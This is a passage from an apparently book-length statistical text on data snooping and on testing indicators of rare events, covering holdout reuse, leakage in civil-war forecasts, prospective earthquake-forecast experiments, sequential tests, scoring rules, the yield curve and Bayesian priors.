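She has to repeat the whole search each time she leaves out an event. If she keeps the lucky indicator from the first search and only tests it on each omitted event, it catches four of the five events again. If she reruns the search on 1,000 worthless candidates, each winner has only a 10% chance of catching the omitted event, so she averages 0.5 hits in five rounds. Repeating the search protects against mistaking a good fit for a good forecast. But the five rounds share most of their events, so they are not independent tests, and most of them use later events to predict an earlier one. To get a p-value, she would have to run the entire procedure on null records.

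The last design holds back some companies or places for testing. *Is There Any Hope for Data Miners?*, a section of the book *Nerds on Wall Street*, suggests that stock-market researchers set aside half the companies, for example those whose ticker symbols fall in the second half of the alphabet. Forecasters of crises or earthquakes can develop an indicator on some countries or faults and test it on the others. This shows whether the indicator fits only the peculiarities of one place, and it may supply more events than any single country has. But a failure may mean only that the other countries are different.

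Crises also spread across borders. Suppose the held-back countries had eight banking crises, six of which began in 2008. The holdout then contains about three independent events, and an indicator that gave warnings worldwide in 2007 gets six hits for what may be one coincidence. If the countries used in the search also had crises in 2008, the holdout is not really new data. The analyst would have to hold back those years in every country, which would leave fewer events in both the search and the holdout.

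### Using the holdout more than once

*Nerds on Wall Street* warns that an analyst who goes back to the holdout data is mining it too. Traders with daily data have enough to divide into three sets, one for the search, one for repeated checks, and one kept "in the vault" for a final test. If the record had only five events, the vault would contain one or two of them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a reused holdout can be even when data are plentiful. They simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so that no rule could predict the label more than half the time. They used half the cases for training and half as a holdout. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was larger than about one standard deviation,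 then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half into one rule. The rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time in both halves, because they had used both halves to choose the attributes.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. She can use the training data freely. To check a result, she submits it to the algorithm, which compares its value in the training and holdout halves. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, she gets back the training value, so she learns only that the halves roughly agree. If they differ by more, she gets the holdout value with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation,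 with 20 weakly predictive attributes, the analyst could still find a good rule.

This works because the holdout is large. Leaving out constant factors, checking K results to within an error of τ, with probability 1 − β that all the answers are right, takes about

ln(K/β)/τ²

independent observations if the budget is one. To check the hit rates of 100 candidates to within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence, the analyst would need about 190 held-out events. The constants in the proof, which Dwork and colleagues do not intend for direct use, raise this to more than 300,000. With a holdout of two events, a single event changes the hit rate by 50 points, and noise large enough to hide one event would hide the result.

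With so few events, an analyst can quickly make a holdout useless. Suppose she tries 20 worthless candidates, each in alarm 10% of the time, and sees which of the two held-out events each one catches. The chance that at least one candidate catches both events is 18%. But she can also combine a candidate that catches the first event with one that catches the second, in a rule that raises an alarm when either does. This gives her a 77% chance of being able to build a rule that catches both events. The combined rule would be in alarm about 19% of the time, so its uncorrected p-value would be about 3.6%, which looks significant.

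A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and limits the number of yes answers. The same idea works with two events if a colleague keeps the holdout, tells the analyst only whether a candidate caught both events, and stops at the first yes. Every answer before that is no, so the analyst cannot tailor the next candidate to one particular event. The chance of a false pass is at most 1% times the number of tries, or 5% after five. This method needs no extra events, but the colleague must not reveal how close each candidate came.

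### Leakage in forecasts of civil war

A holdout can also fail on its first use because of leakage, in which information from the test period, or from after the forecast date, reaches the indicator being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They then examined forecasts of civil war, where several researchers had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

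They found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested the models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of them. In the fourth, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen case of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

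*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study, describes a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Over 95% of the values in the 2016 paper's test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps using both the training data and the outcomes of the test cases, so the filled-in values depended on whether a war had broken out.

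The leak helped their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, more than it helped logistic regression. For some variables, the invented values for peaceful cases fell mostly in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in that range indicate peace. In a simple logistic regression, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a variable increases, so the model cannot pick out a range in the middle. The table gives the AUC of each model before and after correction.

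| Model | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The corrected scores remove the evidence for the random forest's advantage. They are a poor guide to which model is best, because nearly all the test data are still missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse using such a test. Two of the other papers reused training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, and the fourth used variables that were stand-ins for war itself. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. Two published critiques of the 2016 paper missed the leak, and it remained in the revised code.

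An analyst of share crashes can cause leakage in less obvious ways. She might define high credit growth as the top tenth of all 600 months, although nobody in month 300 could have known where that cutoff would be. She might remove a trend fitted to the whole record, or fill a missing month by averaging the readings on either side. Each step should use only data from before the forecast date. In a leave-one-out test, which uses later data anyway, each step should at least exclude the held-out event and the gap around it.

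Avoiding leakage does not solve the shortage of events. In one of the 12 papers, Blair and Sambanis tested their model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than any of the four it was meant to outperform. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without reporting any significance test or measure of uncertainty.

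### Using the figures available at the time

Governments often publish a first estimate of an economic figure and revise it later, sometimes more than once. A test that uses today's database therefore relies on information that forecasters did not have at the time, even if every date is correct.

In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) examined the best-known American indicator of this kind, which combines several economic series and is supposed to turn down before the economy does. Earlier researchers had fitted a forecasting equation to the whole record, or fitted it to one part and tested it on the rest. Diebold and Rudebusch instead repeated the forecasts with the figures available on each date. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, they found that the index helped to predict industrial production when they used the revised history, but not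 in real time.

Suppose an index's compilers drop a series that did not signal the last recession, add one that would have, and recalculate the index back to the 1950s. The revised history now shows a warning before that recession that nobody received at the time. An analyst who holds back the last recession to test the revised index is using an event that the compilers already used to choose its series.

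Later evidence is more favourable to the index. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that it helped to predict growth in industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009, using data available at the time. The study also criticises the popular shortcut of combining the original figures for the index with the final figures for past production, which obscured the index's predictive value. The wrong data can therefore also make a useful indicator look worse. However, the result is weak evidence that the index can warn of recessions, because it concerns monthly growth and the United States had only three recessions in that time.

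An analyst needs an archive of the figures as first published to run such a test. If none exists, she can use series that nobody revises, such as share prices and interest rates, or delay each series by the time its revisions usually take. The delay makes the test fairer but shortens the warning time.

### Whether a holdout is worth the events

In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2002) disagree with the many economists who regard success on held-back data as the best protection against data mining, the usual name in economics for data snooping. They quote a 1980 statement of that view by Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, that a sound test of predictive ability must rely mainly on out-of-sample forecasts, meaning forecasts for data not used to fit the model.

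Inoue and Kilian call a test unreliable if worthless predictors pass it more often than its significance level allows. In most economic research, the held-back data are already on the researcher's computer, so she can see how well each model forecast them and try another predictor before publishing. An out-of-sample test is then as unreliable as a test on the full record. Either test becomes reliable if she raises its cutoff to allow for the number of predictors tried.

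The choice then depends on which test is more likely to detect a real effect. Inoue and Kilian compared the tests by simulation, starting the forecasts after 30% to 70% of the record. With one candidate, the full-record tests were more likely to detect the effect at every setting. They also simulated a search over two candidates, one of them worthless, using corrected cutoffs. A full-record test for an effect in a known direction still always did better. If the direction was unknown, the full-record test beat a single split but did not always beat repeated forecasts from a moving start date. Weak results on held-back data are therefore poor evidence that a strong result on the full record was spurious.

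Their results are for linear regressions on long records, but the same thing happens when an analyst counts hits. Suppose she has ten events and 1,000 candidates, one of which is real and catches 80% of events in the long run. As in the earlier example with ten events, the real indicator has an 88% chance of reaching the seven hits it needs on the full record. If she instead picks the best candidate on the first five events and requires three hits on the last five, the real indicator wins the search and passes the test only 63% of the time. If all the candidates are worthless, the chance of a false pass is about 0.9% either way.

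One reply to Inoue and Kilian is that relationships change. Suppose an indicator catches the first seven of ten events and misses the last three. It passes the corrected test on the full record, but someone deciding whether to trust it now should care most about the last three events. If it still caught 70% of events, it would miss three in a row only 2.7% of the time. Inoue and Kilian see an advantage in full-record tests because they can detect a relationship that held for only part of the record. This helps someone asking whether the relationship ever existed, but someone who needs a warning next year has to know whether it still holds. Inoue and Kilian accept that out-of-sample tests may suit real-time forecasting.

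A holdout also protects against undisclosed searches, whereas a correction is reliable only if the count of candidates is right. If the analyst in the ten-event example reports 1,000 candidates but tried 100,000 independent ones, the chance of a false pass on the full record is about 60%, not 0.9%. With a holdout that she has never seen, the chance is still 0.9%, even if she has forgotten how many candidates she tried.

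This second reply requires a holdout that the researcher has not seen, which is nearly impossible for famous events. An economist who holds back the crisis of 2008 still knows that house prices and bank debt were high before it, and will probably include both in her list of candidate indicators. Holding back past crises can catch errors in her calculations, but it cannot remove the effect of her memory on which indicators she chooses. Only events that have not happened yet avoid this problem.

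Inoue and Kilian seem right about the usual case, in which a researcher splits a record she already knows and reports how the best model did. Such a split gives little protection against data snooping and uses up scarce events. A holdout is worthwhile when someone else controls it, the analyst tests only one or a few candidates on it, and it contains enough events for a real indicator to pass.

### How much to hold back

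The following advice assumes about 1,000 candidates and an alarm fraction of 0.1. The numbers refer to independent events.

- With fewer than five events, hold back nothing. Even a perfect score on four events would not survive the correction, so a split can only make things worse. Treat the best indicator as an idea to test on later events.
- With five to nine events, search the whole record and correct for the search by rerunning it on null records. Leave out one event at a time to see whether the result depends on a single crisis. If other countries had crises in different years, hold those countries back.
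- With ten to fourteen events, the corrected test on the full record is still more likely to recognise a real indicator. Hold back the last three to five events only if nobody can reconstruct the search or if the relationship may have changed, and test one candidate on them.
- With fifteen or more events, a holdout becomes affordable. If the analyst searches ten events and holds back the last five, an indicator that catches 80% of events wins the search and then catches at least three of the five about 91% of the time.

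## Fixing the rule and testing it on events still to come

If an analyst fixes her rule today and publishes it, its record on the next few crises is fair evidence, no matter how many candidates she tried on past crises. Researchers call this a prospective test. Under the strict definition used by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group that tests earthquake forecasts, a prospective test uses only data gathered after the modellers submitted their model (*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, 2024). The drawback is that analysts have to wait for the events to happen.

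### What to fix and publish

If the analyst leaves anything open, she or her critics can settle it later in their own favour. Luen and Stark recount that participants in the dispute over the VAN group's predictions of Greek earthquakes disagreed about whether the predictions were too vague to count as predictions, and whether the group had adjusted parts of them afterwards. Seven things need a fixed, public definition, and the table gives an example of each for crashes in a share index.

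| Item | Example | What someone could otherwise change later |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | A fall of at least 20% from the highest month-end value of the past year | Whether a fall of 18% counts |
| Data source | One named index, and credit figures as first published | Which revision of the figures to use |
| Alarm rule | Alarm when yearly credit growth passes 9%, with a cap of 10% on the time in alarm | The threshold |
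| Time window | Each alarm lasts six months | How late a crash may come and still count |
| Reference forecast | Crashes strike at a known average rate, which rises for a year after a crash abroad | How good the indicator has to be |
| Score | Each hit multiplies the evidence by 7, each miss divides it by 3 | Which measure of success to report |
| Stopping rule | Pass at 20, give up at 1/20 | When to stop counting |

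A register has to be public and list every rule an analyst enters, including those she later abandons. A dated copy in a sealed envelope is not enough, because she could seal a thousand rules and open only one that worked. If all thousand are worthless and each is in alarm a tenth of the time, about ten of them will catch both of the next two crises by chance.

### Why one rule needs so few events

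A rule fixed in advance and tested on later events needs no correction for the search that produced it. With an alarm fraction of 0.1, it needs to predict only two out of two events to pass the usual 5% test, whereas the best of 1,000 candidates needed five out of five.

The analyst can test several rules if she sets a stricter threshold for each. With ten rules, she can require a p-value of 0.5% instead of 5%, which a rule would reach with three hits in three. Testing ten rules therefore takes one more event than testing one. In the invented record, that means waiting about ten more years, so it is usually better to test only one or two.

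### A test that may be checked after every event

The usual p-value assumes that the analyst decided in advance how many events to wait for. Few people could wait for five crises without looking at the score after each. But someone who recalculates the p-value after every event, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, gives a worthless indicator many chances to pass. A worthless indicator with an alarm fraction of 0.1 has about a 9% chance of passing at some point in the first 20 events, and this chance keeps rising with more events.

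A running test avoids this by treating the claim as a series of bets. Suppose the analyst claims a hit rate h of 0.7 with an alarm fraction a of 0.1. If the claim is right, a hit has probability 0.7, and if the indicator is worthless, it has probability 0.1. Each hit therefore multiplies the evidence by

h/a = 0.7/0.1 = 7,

and each miss multiplies it by

(1 − h)/(1 − a) = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

The evidence starts at 1, and the indicator passes if the evidence ever reaches 20. Two hits with no misses raise it to 49, so the indicator passes. If a miss comes before the second hit, the evidence is only about 16 after that hit, but a third hit would then raise it to 114.

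For a worthless indicator, these bets are fair. It gets the factor 7 a tenth of the time and the factor 1/3 the rest of the time, so the average factor is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets still has one dollar on average, whenever he decides to stop. If he had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, stopping there would leave him with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible. The probability that a worthless indicator ever reaches the bar of 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the analyst checks after every event indefinitely. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. In this example the probability is only about 1.9%, because the evidence moves in large steps and usually jumps well past 20 when it crosses the bar.

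An indicator that performs as claimed needs 3.9 events on average to pass. The next table shows the wait at one event per ten years, the base rate in the invented record.

| Events so far | Average wait | Chance that an indicator with h = 0.7 has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 years | 49% |
| 4 | 40 years | 70% |
| 5 | 50 years | 85% |
| 8 | 80 years | 95% |

Fifty years is too long to wait to find out whether a crash indicator works. If the same rule covers ten countries whose crises are independent, a crisis occurs in one of them about once a year, and the average wait falls to four years.

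Bad indicators fail sooner. Three misses in a row bring the evidence down to 1/27, below the lower bar of 1/20. The first three events are all misses for 73% of worthless indicators, but for only 2.7% of indicators with a hit rate of 0.7.

The claimed hit rate should be realistic. An indicator that catches 30% of events with an alarm fraction of 0.1 does three times as well as chance, but if its owner claims a hit rate of 70%, the evidence for it will shrink in the long run. With that claim, the evidence grows only if the true hit rate is above about 36%. The cap on alarms matters even more. If alarms cover 20% of the time instead of 10%, the evidence for a worthless indicator is multiplied by 1.67 on average at each event, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

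This version of the test doesn't count false alarms unless they use up the cap. A stricter version updates the evidence every month, multiplying it by the probability of that month's outcome under the indicator divided by its probability under the reference forecast. At one event per 120 months, the claim implies a monthly probability of 5.8% during an alarm and 0.28% otherwise, while the reference forecast is always 0.83%. A year of alarm without an event then cuts the evidence to 54% of its previous level, and nine years with neither an alarm nor an event multiply it by 1.8. The monthly version uses more of the record, but it needs a base rate that is roughly right. If crises become more frequent for some unrelated reason, the evidence for an indicator that simply predicts more of them will grow.

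### The reference forecast

In the example so far, the indicator only had to beat alarms at random times. A fair comparison also accounts for the base rate in each place and whatever is known about clustering. Luen and Stark describe an algorithm whose owners claimed that it had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a p-value below 1%. The calculation allowed for differences between regions but ignored clustering in time and held the alarms fixed. The p-value therefore compares the algorithm with a weak baseline, though this does not show that the algorithm failed.

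Each hit adds less evidence when the reference forecast is better. Suppose the indicator raises most of its alarms after a crisis in a neighbouring country, when everybody already expects trouble, and the reference forecast places 35% of crises in those months. A hit now multiplies the evidence by 0.7/0.35 = 2 instead of 7, so it takes five hits in a row to pass 20.

Zhuang and Sornette express the choice of opponent in terms of the logarithmic score, which charges a forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Let H_random be the average charge for a forecast that knows only the overall rate, H_true the charge for a forecaster who knows the true process, and L the charge for an actual model. Then

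H_random − H_true = (H_random − L_reference) + (L_reference − L_new) + (L_new − H_true).

The left side is everything predictable about the events. The first term on the right is what the reference forecast already captures, the second is what the new model adds, and the third is what nobody has found yet. A model can have a large total gain over random timing and still add nothing in the second term. In earthquake forecasting, the standard reference is ETAS, which models how earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette report that the best models in prospective tests are nearly always versions of ETAS, and that the many proposed non-seismic precursors have not shown consistent skill.

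The running test measures the second term, because the logarithm of the evidence is the total gain over the reference forecast. An indicator that achieves h = 0.7 and a = 0.1 gains 1.03 per event on average, and the evidence threshold of 20 corresponds to a total gain of 3.0.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters

After a crisis, journalists look for the people who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about economists who foresaw the crash of 2008 and weather services that missed a storm. It also mentions the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and acquitted by the Supreme Court in 2015. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict one every time.

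Scoring forecasts only in the months when a crisis occurred rewards exaggerating the risk. Suppose a crisis strikes in 1% of months, and a forecaster who announces the same probability p every month receives a penalty of (1 − p)² in a month with a crisis and p² in a month without one. Over all months, her average penalty is lowest at p = 0.01, the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If the judges keep only the crisis months, her average penalty is lowest at p = 1.

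Lerch and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Their "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome. Their "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a very large amount when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the mean squared error of each forecaster.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
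| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are useless, but they beat the perfect forecaster's when only the largest outcomes are scored. This can happen even when the forecasts are full probability distributions. If the outcomes are predictable enough, the perfect forecaster wins on the largest ones too, but rare, sudden events are seldom that predictable.

Giving extreme outcomes more weight does not solve the problem either. If the judges multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the forecaster does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y), and so exaggerates the probability of the outcomes with the most weight. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that weight thresholds instead. Whatever the outcome, such a score measures how well the forecaster judged the probability of passing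 each high threshold, so false alarms also worsen her score. In their simulation, these scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again. They saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed one.

Scores that give extra weight to extreme events may not be needed. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues chose the sample size so that, under the correct forecast, the expected number of observations in the extreme region was five. For very extreme thresholds, a test with the ordinary logarithmic score was much more likely to identify the correct forecast than tests with the weighted scores, because it also used the observations outside that region. This advantage is greatest when one of the competing forecasts is exactly right, which real forecasts never are. For alarms, it is best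 to score every month and report the miss rate and the alarm fraction together, as on the error diagram.

### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh published a forecast that the next would come around 1988, and the US Geological Survey endorsed a 95% probability that it would strike before 1993. Researchers installed many instruments in the area. The next magnitude 6.0 earthquake came in September 2004.

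The forecast failed this truly prospective test. It got the place and size right but the time wrong, so someone who had left the time window open could have claimed a success. Zhuang and Sornette describe the failure as a blow to the theory behind the forecast, in which each section of a fault produces similar earthquakes at fairly regular intervals.

Bakun and Lindh also gave their forecast more certainty than six earthquakes could support. The five intervals between the earthquakes average 21.9 years, with a standard deviation of 7.2 years. If the intervals follow a normal distribution, the next earthquake had a 95% chance of striking by about 2005, not 1993. Bakun and Lindh got a narrower range by treating the 1934 earthquake as having come early. That decision was defensible, but it removed most of the variation from the record.

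### The California experiments

Seismologists made prospective testing routine in California. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group asked researchers how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more to expect in each map cell and magnitude range. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) calls this test the first competitive evaluation of forecasts of future earthquakes. The modellers could use only data from before 2006. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) notes that this effectively removes the worry about overfitting. *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) counts 31 qualifying earthquakes between 2006 and 2010.

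CSEP took over from RELM and made the conditions stricter. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups handed over their code, and the testing centre ran it every day without them. Every model used the same earthquake catalogue, the same 0.1 by 0.1 degree map cells and the same 30 km depth limit. Each forecast started at midnight and could use only earlier earthquakes. The modellers could not adjust their parameters during the experiment.

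*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) evaluates 51,625 forecasts from 27 models between August 2007 and August 2018. In that time, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more struck the region. The paper first compares the forecasts with what happened for the 21 models that covered this magnitude range and changed over time. The locations of the earthquakes were consistent with 15 of these models and the magnitudes with 20.

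Whether a model's forecast number of earthquakes agreed with the observed number depends on the test. Only two models pass if the test assumes a Poisson distribution, in which events are independent, but 20 pass with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for clusters and so has wider limits. The abstract of an earlier version, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, put the share of models consistent with the observed number at about a quarter, while the published abstract puts it at about 95%. Allowing for clusters is more realistic, but wider limits are also easier to satisfy, and the large difference in results shows why the scoring method should be fixed in advance too. Nobody could change the forecasts afterwards, and CSEP keeps them so that anyone can apply a new test, although a test chosen after the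 outcomes are known is no longer fully prospective.

Beating a benchmark is harder. Bayona and colleagues chose as their benchmark a model whose forecast never changes and which had beaten other such models for 15 years. They measured each model's information gain over the benchmark per map cell in which an earthquake struck. Information gain is a version of the logarithmic score. Between January 2009 and September 2010, a period with two large earthquake sequences, the best two models gained nearly 5.85. In the quieter period before, the best had gained about 1.25. During three months of 2012 that included a swarm, a burst of earthquakes with no single main shock, even the best models did not significantly beat the benchmark.

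Most of this skill therefore seems to come from forecasting aftershocks. Every forecast was too low on the days when the four largest bursts of activity began, but in the two weeks after three of them, over 80% of the models again matched the daily counts. The forecasts are useful to people who have just been through a large earthquake, but they gave hardly any warning of the large earthquakes.

The experiment also revealed mistakes that no reader of a paper would have seen. One model's forecast files implied an earthquake rate more than 4,000 times what its authors had reported, and Bayona and colleagues call for a review of the code. System failures destroyed some forecasts, and a licensing problem ended one model's run. Rules for a prospective test should state in advance how to treat missing forecasts, because a model's owner could otherwise find reasons to discard the bad ones.

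Even eleven years was a short test for large events. The supplementary material of Bayona and colleagues lists only seven earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in one comparison period and six in another, and the gains vary widely at the start of each period.

To compare newer models with these, researchers have to reconstruct what the newer ones would have forecast. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran a later model as if it had been operating at the time, and found that it improved on the older models in most periods but not during swarms. Seismologists call this kind of test pseudo-prospective. Each forecast uses only earlier data, but the modellers' knowledge of the decade being tested can still influence the model's design.

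### Currency crises and the crash of 2008

The best-known tests of financial indicators all reconstruct forecasts after the event. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo (1999) tested how well three models proposed before the 1997 Asian crisis would have forecast it if used in late 1996. Two did not give useful forecasts. The third, which counted how many indicators had passed their warning thresholds, was somewhat informative but not reliable. The crisis could not have shaped the models, since they were proposed before it. But nobody had issued these forecasts in 1996, and Berg and Pattillo had to make some of the detailed choices themselves, already knowing the outcome.

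After the global crisis of 2008, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel compared 107 countries and tested more than sixty possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier (*Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, 2009). They could not link most of the commonly cited causes to how badly a country suffered. This failure is stronger evidence than a success would have been, because they chose the candidates after the crisis and so had every opportunity to find a link.

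Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a partly contrary conclusion. They took their candidate indicators from more than eighty earlier papers, which had most often found central banks' foreign reserves and past exchange-rate movements useful. Countries with larger reserves in 2007 did better on several measures of the crisis, and a currency that had recently risen in real terms was more likely to fall. Frankel and Saravelos think they found more than Rose and Spiegel because they measured the crisis from late 2008 to early 2009 instead of by calendar year.

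Their result deserves more trust than the best result of a fresh search, because reserves had already stood out as an indicator in earlier crises. But they chose the dates and the six measures of damage after the crisis, so it is not a prospective test. If a definition of the event had been on record in 2007, the two studies would have had less room to differ. Both studies are about which countries suffered in a crisis that struck almost everywhere at once, and an indicator could identify those countries perfectly without giving any sign that the crisis was coming.

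### The yield curve

Long-term government bonds usually pay more interest than short-term ones. When they pay less, economists say the yield curve has inverted. Campbell Harvey's 1986 doctoral thesis linked the slope of the curve to American economic growth. The curve then inverted before each of the next four recessions, which began in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020. Bond yields are not revised, so these warnings were visible at the time.

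The main idea was public before all four recessions, which few other indicators of rare events can match. But the details were not settled. Analysts compare the ten-year yield with either the two-year or the three-month yield, and they have allowed anywhere from a few months to two years for a recession to follow. The 2020 hit is also odd, because a pandemic that bond traders could not have foreseen in 2019 caused that recession.

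In 2022 the yield curve inverted again, by both measures, and it stayed inverted for about two years. Each month the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the slope of the curve to estimate the probability of a recession a year ahead. In 2023 its published estimate reached about 70%, before the outcome was known. But the American economy grew in 2023 and 2024, and no recession began within two years of the inversion.

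Suppose the rule had been that a recession begins within two years of an inversion. Between 1986 and 2024, a two-year period chosen at random had roughly a 19% chance of containing the start of a recession. Four successes in four alarms would have a p-value of about 0.1%, and four in five about 0.5%, so either would still be good evidence of a link. But if an analyst could have defended three pairs of bonds and three time windows, correcting for the nine possible versions of the rule would raise the second p-value to at most 4.5%, which is much weaker evidence.

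Harvey suggested in early 2023 that the signal might be false this time. He gave his reasons before the outcome was known, and he seems to have been right, but the signal still counts as a false alarm for the published rule. Believers in the rule can also reply that the recession was only late. If they never set a time limit, they can count a recession that began in 2025 or later as a hit, although it would be a miss under a two-year window.

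## Using mechanisms, near misses and prior odds when events are too few

A prospective test will eventually show whether an indicator works, but an analyst who has two or three past events and must make a decision next year can't wait decades for more. No correction can make the evidence from a large search convincing, because with so few events at least one worthless candidate will probably have a perfect score. The analyst then needs evidence from outside the list of events, such as a reason to expect the indicator to work, or observations of something related to the events but more common.

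### Prior odds

Bayes' rule combines such a reason with the record. The *prior odds* are the odds that an indicator is real, judged without looking at how it did on the events. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of its hits and misses if it is real, divided by their probability if it is worthless. The updated odds are

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

With k hits in m events, the likelihood ratio is (h/a)ᵏ × ((1 − h)/(1 − a))ᵐ⁻ᵏ, which is the same as the running evidence in a prospective test. If a real indicator always hits, five hits in five events at a = 0.1 give a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1⁵ = 100,000. If one candidate in 1,000 is real, the odds that the indicator is real are then about 100 to 1. If only one in a million is real, the odds are about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

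| Share of such candidates that are real | After two hits in two | After three in three | After five in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

Making the prior ten times higher has about the same effect as observing one more event. Three events can therefore be as convincing for an indicator with a good theoretical basis as five events are for one found by blind search. The table overstates the probabilities because it assumes that a real indicator never misses. If real indicators catch 70% of events, three hits in three events raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 26% instead of 50%.

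This calculation needs no separate correction for the number of candidates, provided that the analyst sets each prior honestly. If she adds every ratio and transformation she can think of, she will have little reason to believe in most of them, and their priors should be low.

Nobody knows the right prior exactly, but one guide is how often similar proposals have worked. This is why a new non-seismic precursor of earthquakes deserves a low prior. An analyst can also calculate how high her prior must have been to justify her conclusion. To be 90% sure that an indicator works after three hits in three events, she must have given it at least a 1 in 112 chance beforehand. After two hits in two, she must have given it at least a 1 in 12 chance. If she reports these figures, readers can judge whether a prior that high was reasonable.

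### Explanations found afterwards

A mechanism raises the prior only if it would have led researchers to the indicator before they saw the result. Suppose an economist publishes a theory that one particular measure of bank debt rises before crashes, and that one in ten such theories is right. If the measure then rises before all three of the crashes that follow, the probability that it is a real indicator is 99%.

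Now suppose that a search of 1,000 candidates finds the same measure, and the economist thinks of the theory afterwards. Economists are good at explaining results, so suppose they can find a convincing explanation for 95% of real indicators and 80% of worthless ones. The explanation then multiplies the odds that the indicator is real by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 54%. An analyst who treats the theory as if it had come first will put the probability at 99%.

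An analyst can test how easily an expert can explain even worthless indicators. She mixes the best indicator from her search with the best ones from a dozen null records, in which no indicator has a real link to crashes. She then asks an expert who has not seen the results to explain why each indicator would come before a crash. If the expert has a good explanation for most of the worthless indicators, a good explanation for the one from the real record adds little evidence that it works.

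A mechanism is more useful if it also predicts something that researchers can check between events. For example, the theory of tipping points predicts how a system will respond to ordinary disturbances long before it tips.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Theorists derived the best-known general warning sign, critical slowing down, from mathematics rather than from a search of past events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, describe the climate with a single variable x, which might be the strength of an ocean current. It changes according to

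dx/dt = −U′(x) + ση(t).

U can be pictured as a landscape whose valleys are the stable states. The first term pulls x downhill, while η is random noise of strength σ. Near the bottom of a valley, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = −αx + ση(t),

where x is now the distance from the bottom and α is the recovery rate. After a disturbance, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). The balance between noise and recovery gives x a variance of σ²/(2α), and two readings a time t apart have a correlation of e^(−αt).

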